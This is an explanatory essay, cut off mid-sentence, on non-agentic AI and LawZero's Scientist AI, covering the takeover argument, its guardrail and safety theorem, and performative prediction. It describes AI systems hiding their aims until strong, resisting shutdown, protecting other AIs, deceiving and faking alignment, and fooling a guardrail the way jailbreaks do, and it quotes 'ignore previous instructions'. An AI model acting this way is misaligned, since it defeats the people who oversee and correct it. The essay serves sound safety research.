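# Non-agentic AI: which catastrophic risks it removes and which it leaves

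## What non-agentic AI is and which catastrophe it is meant to prevent

Non-agentic AI is artificial intelligence designed to have no goals about the world and few or no ways of acting on it. It answers questions, estimates probabilities or explains observations, and people decide what to do with the results. Researchers have proposed versions since at least 2012, under names such as tool AI and oracle AI. A recent version is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Supporters hope to avoid a takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control against the will of the people responsible for it, while keeping most of the benefits of very capable AI, such as faster medical research.

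A route planner and a self-driving car illustrate the difference. A route planner such as Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one on a screen. If the driver turns the other way, it shows a new route. The software in a self-driving car makes much the same comparison, but it also steers, brakes and replans until the car arrives.

### The takeover argument

The argument for expecting a takeover has four premises:

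1. Developers build AI systems that exceed people in the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and programming.
2. These systems plan and act towards goals.
3. Their goals differ from what people want.
4. A system with such goals gains power over people, because power helps with almost any goal, and then keeps it.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a similar argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), his critique of the research group now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he summarised the institute's view, an AI vastly smarter than people would probably have a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes that it tries to maximise. The things people value are a tiny part of what such a score could reward, so unless somebody designed the score with great care, the AI would remake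 the world into something people did not want, and they could not stop it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent and much longer case. It gives two main reasons to expect an AI system to have the wrong goals. Developers may write down a goal with a loophole in it, much as legislators write laws that people can obey to the letter while defeating their purpose. Or developers may write down the right goal, but the system may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and safety testing and different behaviour in use.

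An AI system could seek power without malice, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off, so avoiding being switched off is useful for nearly every goal. A system still weaker than its makers would do best to hide its aims until it was strong enough to pursue them openly. Any bargain it made with people would last only while neither side could be sure of winning. It could act without robots by paying people, breaking into infrastructure or influencing leaders.

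This argument is not a proof. Bengio and colleagues concede that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to establish, and they argue for precaution because the outcome would be extreme. The last premise also assumes both a motive and an ability. The motive follows from simple reasoning about means and ends, but the ability depends on how far the system surpasses people and on what its operator has connected it to.

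Alignment research, the effort to give AI the right goals, tries to make the third premise false. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the design had to be right on the first attempt, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked it. A non-agentic design makes the second premise false instead. A system without goals has no wrong goals, so nobody has to choose the right ones before switching it on.

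With superhuman general intelligence, the route planner would produce better routes. A car with the same intelligence could not arrive if it were switched off, so a good enough plan for arriving would include a way to prevent that.

### Three pillars of agency

That argument depends heavily on the concepts of a goal and of agency, the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree.

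Affordances are the actions a system can take in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be brilliant and still have none. A language model with internet access, by contrast, can send emails and execute code, an example from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview of its project.

Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and choosing outputs to bring them about. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. An ordinary statistical classifier is not, because its average training penalty is lowest when its forecasts match the true frequencies. Suppose a program forecasts rain with probability p, and its training penalises it by −log p on wet days and −log(1 − p) on dry ones. If it rains on a fraction q of days with the same observed conditions, the average penalty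 is lowest at p = q. If the developer doubles the penalty on wet days, the lowest average penalty moves to p = 2q/(1 + q), so the program forecasts a 2/3 chance of rain when the true chance is 1/2. The forecast now reflects the developer's preference as well as the data. Bengio and colleagues count such a classifier as having a preference, which seems right, though biasing a forecast towards rain is very different from planning to make it rain.

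Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. Both the route planner and today's self-driving car have a narrow form of it, but they differ on the other two pillars. The planner can only display a route and has no goal of getting anyone to follow it, while the car can steer itself and has the goal of reaching a destination.

The 2025 paper's central claim is that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers of takeover, so removing any one of them would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". The same section also makes the stronger claim that removing one pillar is enough to eliminate agency altogether. By 2026, the LawZero overview had softened this to say that removing a pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks", which is easier to defend. The support for the claim comes from imagining each pillar gone and asking what harm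 remains, not from experiments.

The pillars are also not equally easy to restrict. Affordances are hard to eliminate in any useful system, because a system whose answers people read can affect the world through its readers. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is true even of a system on an isolated computer, because its operators still talk to it. Reducing intelligence works, but it removes what people wanted from the system. Safety therefore depends mostly on restricting goal-directedness, the pillar that is hardest for an outsider to inspect. It is much easier to verify that a system has no internet connection than that it has no goal. Partly for this reason, the Scientist AI plan restricts two pillars instead of one.

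### The family of designs

**Tool AI** computes and displays results for a person, who decides what to do with them. The discussion forum LessWrong credits the term to Karnofsky, who defined it by contrast with an agent. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool reports it along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. Removing the execution step limits the system's affordances. Karnofsky believed that removing it also dealt with goal-directedness, because neither calculating nor reporting is an instruction to change the world.

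**Oracles** are AI systems whose only output is answers to questions. A pocket calculator, for example, is a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even in this restricted form. The definition limits what the system can do but leaves open whether it has goals. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either a tool without agency or an agent confined to answering questions. Karnofsky insisted on the distinction because the oracles he had read about were agents in a box, whose motives had to be contained, and he wanted a system without motives.

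The engineer Eric Drexler proposed **AI services** in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Instead of one general agent, he described a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited resources and a definite end. Together they could do everything a general AI might do, including developing further services. A single service may well pursue a goal within its task, but the design limits how far and how long it can do so and which actions it can take.

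**Narrow AI** limits a system's intelligence to one kind of task. Developers either train the system on data for that task or distill the skill from a more general model. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent that controls a heavy vehicle but knows only about driving. This makes the first premise of the takeover argument false, but the second still holds. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents may be safe enough to operate where their capabilities are small, but they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

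**Scientist AI** tries to keep intelligence general and high while reducing goal-directedness and affordances. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. Its training must never reward it for the effects its answers have on the world. A route planner built this way would give the probability that a given road gets the driver there by six, but would not recommend a road. A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the Predictor to judge. LawZero allows the generator more freedom, including to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor must approve everything it proposes. The planned uses are helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents that others have built, and research towards safer superhuman AI.

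### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tools

Karnofsky claimed in 2012 that a general AI could run as a tool and that programmers would naturally build it as one. He wrote that practically all existing software worked that way. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, acted as an agent on television but could have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each instead. He also guessed, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring the possible actions before carrying any out, so a programmer could keep the scoring and leave out the execution. He argued that a tool would let people look at a plan before anything happened, and experiment on it, while the institute's approach depended entirely on a theory that nobody could test first.

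Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued the opposing view in an earlier essay. He held that even a pure question-answerer needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and something has to guide the search for them. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's reply that this argument was vague and ignored the obvious counterexample of modern software, which searches powerfully and then only displays what it found.

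In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) left open whether a tool might be the best design, but denied that it avoided the hard problems. He was criticizing a few lines of pseudocode that Karnofsky had written for a general-purpose tool modeled on Google Maps. The pseudocode turns the user's request into a score, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the highest-scoring action.

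Yudkowsky pointed out that no machine can check every action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, a toy with known rules, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20. A real planner takes shortcuts, and these help determine which plan it produces.

The planner must also report its plans to users, who may be unable to check them. If it recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, no user can confirm that by reading the sequence. The designer may therefore ask for plans that users will understand, or explanations that leave users with accurate beliefs, but the program is then choosing its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The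 patient despairs and ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

He also thought Karnofsky was wrong about programmers' habits. Cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He wrote that AI researchers were more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" Google Maps.

Their exchange continued in the comments, where Karnofsky proposed a test case using AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent. AIXI would print its plan, and people would question the plan and carry out nothing until it looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, by means that no human could interpret, so it would have no readable plan to print. He added that people who ask what a plan will do are always asking about the effects they care about. If a plan rescues someone's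 grandmother from a fire but destroys her music collection, the program will mention the music only if it has information that the music matters.

Karnofsky replied that ordinary developers overcome such obstacles all the time. Drivers can't read the inner workings of Google Maps either, he argued, but the map is perfectly clear to them. Yudkowsky thought the comparison proved little about anything as complex as a brain, and he pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest, which blended 107 algorithms. They still disagreed at the end about how much ordinary software can teach anyone about general AI.

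Yudkowsky was closer to right than Karnofsky about what developers would build. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as focused on general-purpose agents. Karnofsky had changed his view years earlier. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He also wrote that deep learning made transparent reasoning much harder to get than he had assumed. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not rule it out. The essayist Gwern went further and argued that agents would beat tools on ability and economic value. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) quotes this view in its retrospective on the exchange.

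The exchange did not settle whether a general system without goals is possible. Yudkowsky showed that one natural specification introduces a goal at the step where the system explains its answer, but he did not show that every specification must introduce one. Scientist AI is best read as an attempt at a specification that avoids this, because its Predictor gives a number and is not rewarded for persuading anyone.

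### Why chat assistants do not count

A model's agency depends on how developers trained it and what they connected it to. Today's chat assistants differ from oracles on both counts, even though they too answer questions with text.

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing. Fornasiere and colleagues do not consider the result goal-directed, at least as a model of the text it learned from. Next, developers tune the model to follow instructions and reward it for answers that human raters approve of. This training favours answers that win approval, whether or not they are true, and Bengio and colleagues say that goals arise at this stage. Finally, operators add tools such as web search, email and code execution. By then the assistant has a good deal of all three pillars.

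Taking the tools away would lower the model's affordances but leave the tuning in place. The result would be roughly the agent in a box that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Skipping the tuning would not be enough either, because an untuned model can still behave like an agent by imitation. If a prompt describes someone with a goal, the model writes what a person with that goal would probably write. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models deceived people when deception served a goal, and others in which models pretended to be aligned with what people wanted.

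The behavior of chat assistants, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about non-agentic AI. Direct evidence has to come from systems built to the non-agentic design. In March 2026, LawZero said its own system was still under construction, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

### The routes that may stay open

A non-agentic design constrains the system but not the people who use it. They keep their goals and their ability to act, and a good oracle supplies the intelligence they were short of, so a person with such a machine has all three pillars. Reading notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* list among an oracle's drawbacks that it could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else and that it offers limited protection against foolish use. Bengio and colleagues present Scientist AI as a defence against accidental loss of control, and say that preventing misuse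 will take further measures, including law.

The AI's answers could themselves lead to catastrophe, because a prediction that people hear can change the event it was about, even if no human or machine intended it to.

The other routes depend on people's choices. A user can turn an answering system into an agent by writing a wrapper, which is code that asks the model what to do, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Developers may decide that agents are worth more and build them even if safer designs exist. Someone who wants to kill a great many people may need only instructions, which an answering system can give. A small group with privileged access could use superhuman advice to seize or keep power. Governments, companies and ordinary people may come to rely on AI advice so heavily that they can no longer judge it or do without it.

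## How the Scientist AI is trained and what its safety proof covers

Bengio's group suspects that today's language models acquire implicit agency, goal-seeking that no designer specified, both by imitating human writing and by learning to win approval. In April 2026, Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He suspects that the models learned this from human text, because people protect their own kind and the behaviour earns a model no obvious reward. Bengio is guessing from the models' behaviour, but the AI company Anthropic has more direct evidence about the effect of training text. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Anthropic found that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviours makes a model more likely to reproduce them.

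In discussing approval training, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 *Science* paper in which Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI weakens people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent. This shows that flattery does harm, but not that approval training causes flattery. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing a hidden goal when they found that some leading models resist shutdown while a task is unfinished. Training that rewards finished tasks could explain this, but so could imitation of people, who also resist interruption.

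LawZero wants to remove both sources. It would address imitation by relabeling the training data, and approval by changing what training rewards.

### From text to probabilities

The Predictor would learn from roughly the same raw text as other models, but a step called contextualisation would first sort it into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the output of executed programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. It is true that the page stated this, whether or not the Earth accelerates upward.

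If the internet filled up with such pages, each one would make an ordinary model more likely to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that, with the labels, each page only improves the model's picture of the people who believe the claim. The labels also let a user ask whether X is true, instead of what a person would say about X. Chat assistants don't have separate forms for these two questions.

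The factual form would be of little use if it were limited to physics and mathematics. On most subjects people want to ask about, such as psychology, history or someone's intentions, the only evidence is what people have said. So whenever the data record that someone claimed X, the design also requires the Predictor to estimate whether X is true. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a latent variable.

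The estimate depends on how well each possibility explains the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug has a 20% chance of working before anyone comments on it. Its maker would announce success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, so its announcement raises the chance only to 27%. An independent laboratory would report success 70% of the time if the drug worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, so its report then raises the chance from 27% to 84%.

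The Scientist AI is meant to give the Bayesian posterior probability of anything that people can state in language, mathematics or code. The calculation starts from a prior, which gives every possible causal model of the world a starting weight and favours models with short descriptions. Bayesian updating then shifts weight towards the models that best explain the data. No computer could do this exactly, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate it, with a training penalty that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Honest here means that an answer depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

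The generator, which the 2026 paper calls the Explainer, helps with questions that are too hard to answer in one step. If the question is whether a road will get a driver home by six, the Explainer might propose the statement that a bridge on the way is closed. If the Predictor gives that a 10% chance, and puts the chance of arriving on time at 20% with the bridge closed and 90% with it open, the combined answer is 83%. An immediate answer of 95% would contradict this, and training penalises such contradictions. People can also inspect the proposed statements.

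### The guardrail

The Predictor is surrounded by code that LawZero calls the Scaffold, which controls whether each answer is released. The Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a designated harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. When release would add too much risk, the user receives "noprediction" instead of a number.

In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would cause a designated harm, and the Scaffold withholds the answer.

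The rule limits how much risk the system adds, however large the existing risk is, so it needs the chance of harm if the Scaffold stays silent. LawZero doesn't give that number. Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. If releasing the answer raised the risk from 1% to 30%, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, a 42-fold increase in the odds. If the risk were already 29% because the user would probably succeed anyway, release would add only 0.05, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would let the answer through.

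Log-odds also make the rule stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises a risk from 30% to 40% adds 0.44. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second, even though the second increases the probability of harm far more. Blocking both would require a threshold below 0.44, which would also block more harmless answers. The rule is also designed as if blocking an answer were always safe, which may be false when a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

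An earlier version of the guardrail was deliberately more pessimistic. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed judging an agent's actions by cautious hypotheses, which are theories that remain plausible given the evidence and predict a high risk. They derived limits on the probability of harm under the unknown true theory. The 2026 guardrail instead uses the Predictor's overall probability, which weights each theory by its posterior probability. A theory that predicts a high risk but has little weight therefore has little effect, unless the threshold is low.

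### Consequence invariance

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are slanted. Consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards a model for what its answers cause in the world, is meant to prevent this. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts Brazil's results. He could forecast a defeat and then cause it by playing badly.

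Under this rule, LawZero must fix the dataset before training starts. It can't score the Predictor on events that follow the release of its answers, or choose between saved versions by how well they did in use. Companies often break this rule with other products by releasing two versions and keeping the one that customers prefer. LawZero may add observations of what an answer led to, as ordinary records, to the dataset for a later training run.

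The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail relies on these forecasts. The training penalty for such a forecast depends on its distance from the posterior, not on whether the outcome would be good. In one design suggested by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor's beliefs about the past and about causes come only from the data, and its forecasts follow from those beliefs. A block in the training code stops forecast errors from altering the beliefs.

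The rule also has a mathematical definition, based on relabelling possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way. Training that rewarded one future over an equally probable alternative would fail this test.

A marker on a number line illustrates how much protection this gives. At every tick it moves one step left or right, and the published forecast can shift the chance of a step to the right between 1/4 and 3/4. A Predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally hard towards −5. It could steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection exists only where the future has a suitable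 symmetry, and it is hard to say what the mirror image of an AI's escape from its operator would be. Bengio and colleagues leave open how much the protection covers in practice, and they concede that the property is difficult to test from the outside.

### The theorem

Fornasiere and colleagues describe both the start and the end point of training as harmless. The randomly initialised network at the start has no coherent goals, and the posterior at the end is a calculation with no preference about outcomes. The danger comes from the imperfect Predictors in between, and the 2026 theorem limits the chance that training has produced a dangerous one at any given step.

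The designers first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with its guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of that harm over the whole deployment by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers.

Next, the authors sort all possible Predictors by loss, the training penalty for differing from the posterior, and divide the range into narrow bands. Two quantities then matter:

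- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, before training. It describes networks with random weights that happen to have a given loss.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training increases that share within any band, at any step.

The theorem is then

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share during training is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it is also at most C_bad times R_shell. Bands are necessary because training changes a network's accuracy enormously, so comparing trained networks with typical random ones would reveal little about danger.

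The limit depends heavily on the two factors. In an invented example where R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 10⁴, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. With the same R_shell, the limit rises to 0.1 if C_bad is 10¹¹. If C_bad is 10¹², the limit is 1, so it rules nothing out.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Their formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, and the proof does not use consequence invariance. The same algebra would apply to a system trained by reward, for which C_bad might be gigantic. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad, so the case for safety rests on informal arguments about the size of two unknown numbers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy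 and safety, but this conclusion depends on those informal arguments.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the authors offer a simpler result. If the Predictor gets ever closer to the posterior, and the posterior behind a guardrail is safe, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't guarantee safety at any particular point in training. It also assumes that a guardrail which checks one answer at a time can keep a whole deployment safe, which the authors say designers must check or assume separately. For example, if the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers adds 0.09 to the log-odds of harm, every answer passes. If the effects add up, the total increase of 9 multiplies the odds of harm by about 8,100 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into nearly 1%.

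### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The paper's argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe illness in many users who were healthy at the start. With 100 critical turns in the conversation for each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to allow 10,000 harmful replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

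The paper presents this only as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one flaw can cause thousands of matching errors. If a single flaw caused all 10,000, the share could be as high as 1%.

An appendix replaces independence with geometry. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question, where m of the dimensions matter for the harm. If arrows of a given length point in every direction equally often, the m dimensions account for an average share m/d of the squared error. For any larger share v, the chance of reaching it is at most exp(−dD/2), where

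D = v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r)), with r = m/d.

Suppose that 1% of the dimensions matter and that a Predictor becomes dangerous when they account for 2% of its error. The formula gives about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ with a million dimensions, but 0.82 with 100 dimensions, which rules out almost nothing. Whether dangerous Predictors are rare therefore depends on how many independent ways a network can go wrong, which nobody has measured for a Scientist AI. The paper acknowledges that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions along which networks can vary without much increase in loss.

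The rarity of purposeful behaviour isn't enough on its own to ensure safety, either, because training can select for it. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrated this with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding 100 good moves in a row. Go programs still win all the time, because rewards for winning guide their training to those rare strategies. Bengio argues that nothing in the Predictor's training steers it towards harm in this way.

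Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if a feature it responds to happened to correlate with danger. To test for this, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing networks with the same loss and checking whether anything that steers training, such as the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. They also suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little, because sampling could not confirm a share as small as 10⁻¹². Even a trillion networks would contain only about one example.

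### Could training create a goal anyway?

An inner optimiser is a goal-seeking process that training creates inside a network. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results. They say consequentialist reasoning works on almost any problem, unlike rules of thumb. The other side replies that this argument assumes an agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

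Bengio and colleagues answer that it doesn't matter where the errors come from. An inner optimiser could do serious harm only through a sustained pattern of wrong answers about safety. Every wrong answer adds to the loss, and such patterns are rare among Predictors with equal loss.

This answer partly assumes what the critics dispute. If goal-seeking helps a network to predict, then goal-seeking networks may be common in the low-loss bands, and more of them may be dangerous than the geometry suggests. The penalty for lying may also be very small, because loss is an average. Training must give safety questions a minimum weight, but if that weight is 1% and a network lies on one safety question in 10,000, it lies on only one training question in a million, and the average loss barely changes.

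The safety argument therefore depends heavily on how many lies a catastrophe requires. It covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, and it includes escape from human oversight among them. That requirement plausibly holds for a chatbot that slowly damages its users, but it is less clear that it holds for a guardrail on a powerful agent, because one false approval might let the agent copy itself to an outside server.

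*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong essay about the 2025 proposal, raises a different worry about human data. A model that learns from human text learns to play human characters, some of them malicious. The proposal's answer is contextualisation, which has the Predictor explain what a schemer wrote and never continue the text. This removes the direct pressure to imitate schemers, but the Predictor must still learn how scheming works to explain them well. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents, but they deny that this makes the posterior itself a malicious agent.

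The same essay questions whether the Predictor could learn cause and effect, because observations often fit several causal explanations and someone has to run an experiment to tell them apart. One commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The planned dataset also includes medical studies and replicated experiments, so the Predictor could learn from the actions people took in them. It would have less evidence where nobody has run the relevant experiment, and a guardrail for new kinds of AI agents would face many such cases.

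### Hidden knowledge and shifting meanings

A model's answers may not match what it has inferred. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It may infer that a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera, but still answer that the diamond is safe because a person watching the screen would think so.

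Bengio says his approach doesn't fully solve this. He settles for a one-sided guarantee. The Predictor may fail to reveal something it could have worked out, but people can trust its confident answers. The guardrail would treat uncertainty as a reason to block. Since future harm is never certain, he would ask about its probability, for instance whether the posterior chance of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95, which has a definite answer even if nobody can compute it exactly.

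The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it receives in use. Under that assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove that failures of caution become vanishingly rare as training continues. They define a failure of caution as a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support, such as an answer above 95% where the posterior is below 90%. These failures are rare among typical questions, but an opponent can search for the exceptions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find jailbreaks for chat assistants today. He proposes that the Predictor estimate the reliability of each answer and reject any question where reliability is low. This helps only if the reliability estimates are accurate in the same unusual cases.

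When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme was most likely to prove difficult, he named the meanings of the latent variables. Inside the network, a statement might come to mean something different from what people mean by it. For example, "nobody will come to harm" might come to work like "nobody will report any harm", because the two agree in nearly all the data. Bengio and colleagues expect the wrong meaning to fit badly with translations, measurements and contradicting reports, and so to make the network less accurate. That seems likely for most words, but it is less reassuring for harms that leave few traces, where the data would rarely separate the two meanings. Bengio and colleagues propose tests with paraphrases, translations and pairs of nearly identical statements.

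### Who vouches for the prior and the data?

Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the harm that would really occur. If the dataset contains no evidence of a hazard, the Predictor will miss it, and so will the measure used to certify the Predictor as safe. The researchers say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

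The safety proof assumes that the prior is broad and neutral and that nobody has chosen the data to bring about a particular result. The paper considers such data difficult to construct deliberately and very unlikely to arise by accident, but it does not analyse how to prevent an attack of this kind. Contextualisation gives some protection, because a planted document counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it. An attacker who corrupted the contextualisation step itself could do more, since a false statement labelled as a fact would go straight into the evidence.

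The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. Sorting statements into facts and claims will take judgement. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but LawZero's own rule admits only measurements, program outputs and proofs, so a sentence like that in a medical journal would count as its authors' claim. A strict sorter would leave the Predictor with few established facts outside science and mathematics, while a lenient one would let whoever runs it influence what the Predictor treats as fact.

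People must also decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and leave it open. They note that a definition that held up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope an imperfect definition will be enough here, because only the guardrail and the analysis use it. In his talk, Bengio said that society should make this choice, ideally through democracy.

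### What the authors leave out

The theorem covers one danger, that the Predictor itself turns out to have a hidden goal or behaves as if it had one. Bengio and colleagues place several others outside its scope:

- **Misuse:** people may use an honest Predictor to do harm. The toxin example shows how the guardrail might stop some of them, but the theorem doesn't say how often it would succeed.
- **Honest mistakes:** the Predictor may be wrong because it had too little data or computing power. Such errors can kill people even if no pattern connects them.
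- **Agents built on top:** the Scaffold, or someone else's code, may use the Predictor's answers to choose actions. LawZero is working on an agentic version of its own.
- **Several Predictors interacting:** the guarantee is for a single Predictor, and the authors don't know whether it survives when many of them respond to one another.
- **Attacks through queries:** the authors expect some resistance to hidden instructions such as "ignore previous instructions", because the Predictor treats them as words that somebody wrote. They leave the rest to future work.

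### What LawZero has built so far

None of the arguments has been tested on a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental paper, on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model read one of several sentences. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use the switching-off method during training, so the result suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That gives more reason to worry about today's models, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI would be safe.

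A full test will be expensive because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reported that LawZero had raised about $35 million and that a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper first step, which is to retrain an existing model on contextualised data and see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The first planned use is as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

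## How a prediction can change the event it predicts

An oracle that can only answer questions can still change events, because people act on its answers. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, investors buy and push prices up. A forecast of a fall would also come true, because investors would sell. The question doesn't determine which forecast the oracle should give.

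A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the chance of the event predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning with the example of a lender. A model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the lender charges a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. A prediction can also make the event less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, performative effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

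### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the true chance of failure is 10%. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 97%.

A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because the true chance would then be 10%. A forecast of 60% would also be wrong, because it would start a run. Only 10% and 97% are still correct after the newspaper prints them. Each is a fixed point, meaning that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the true chance of failure after the newspaper publishes p.

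The two forecasts are equally honest, but they don't score equally well. The Brier loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. The expected loss is

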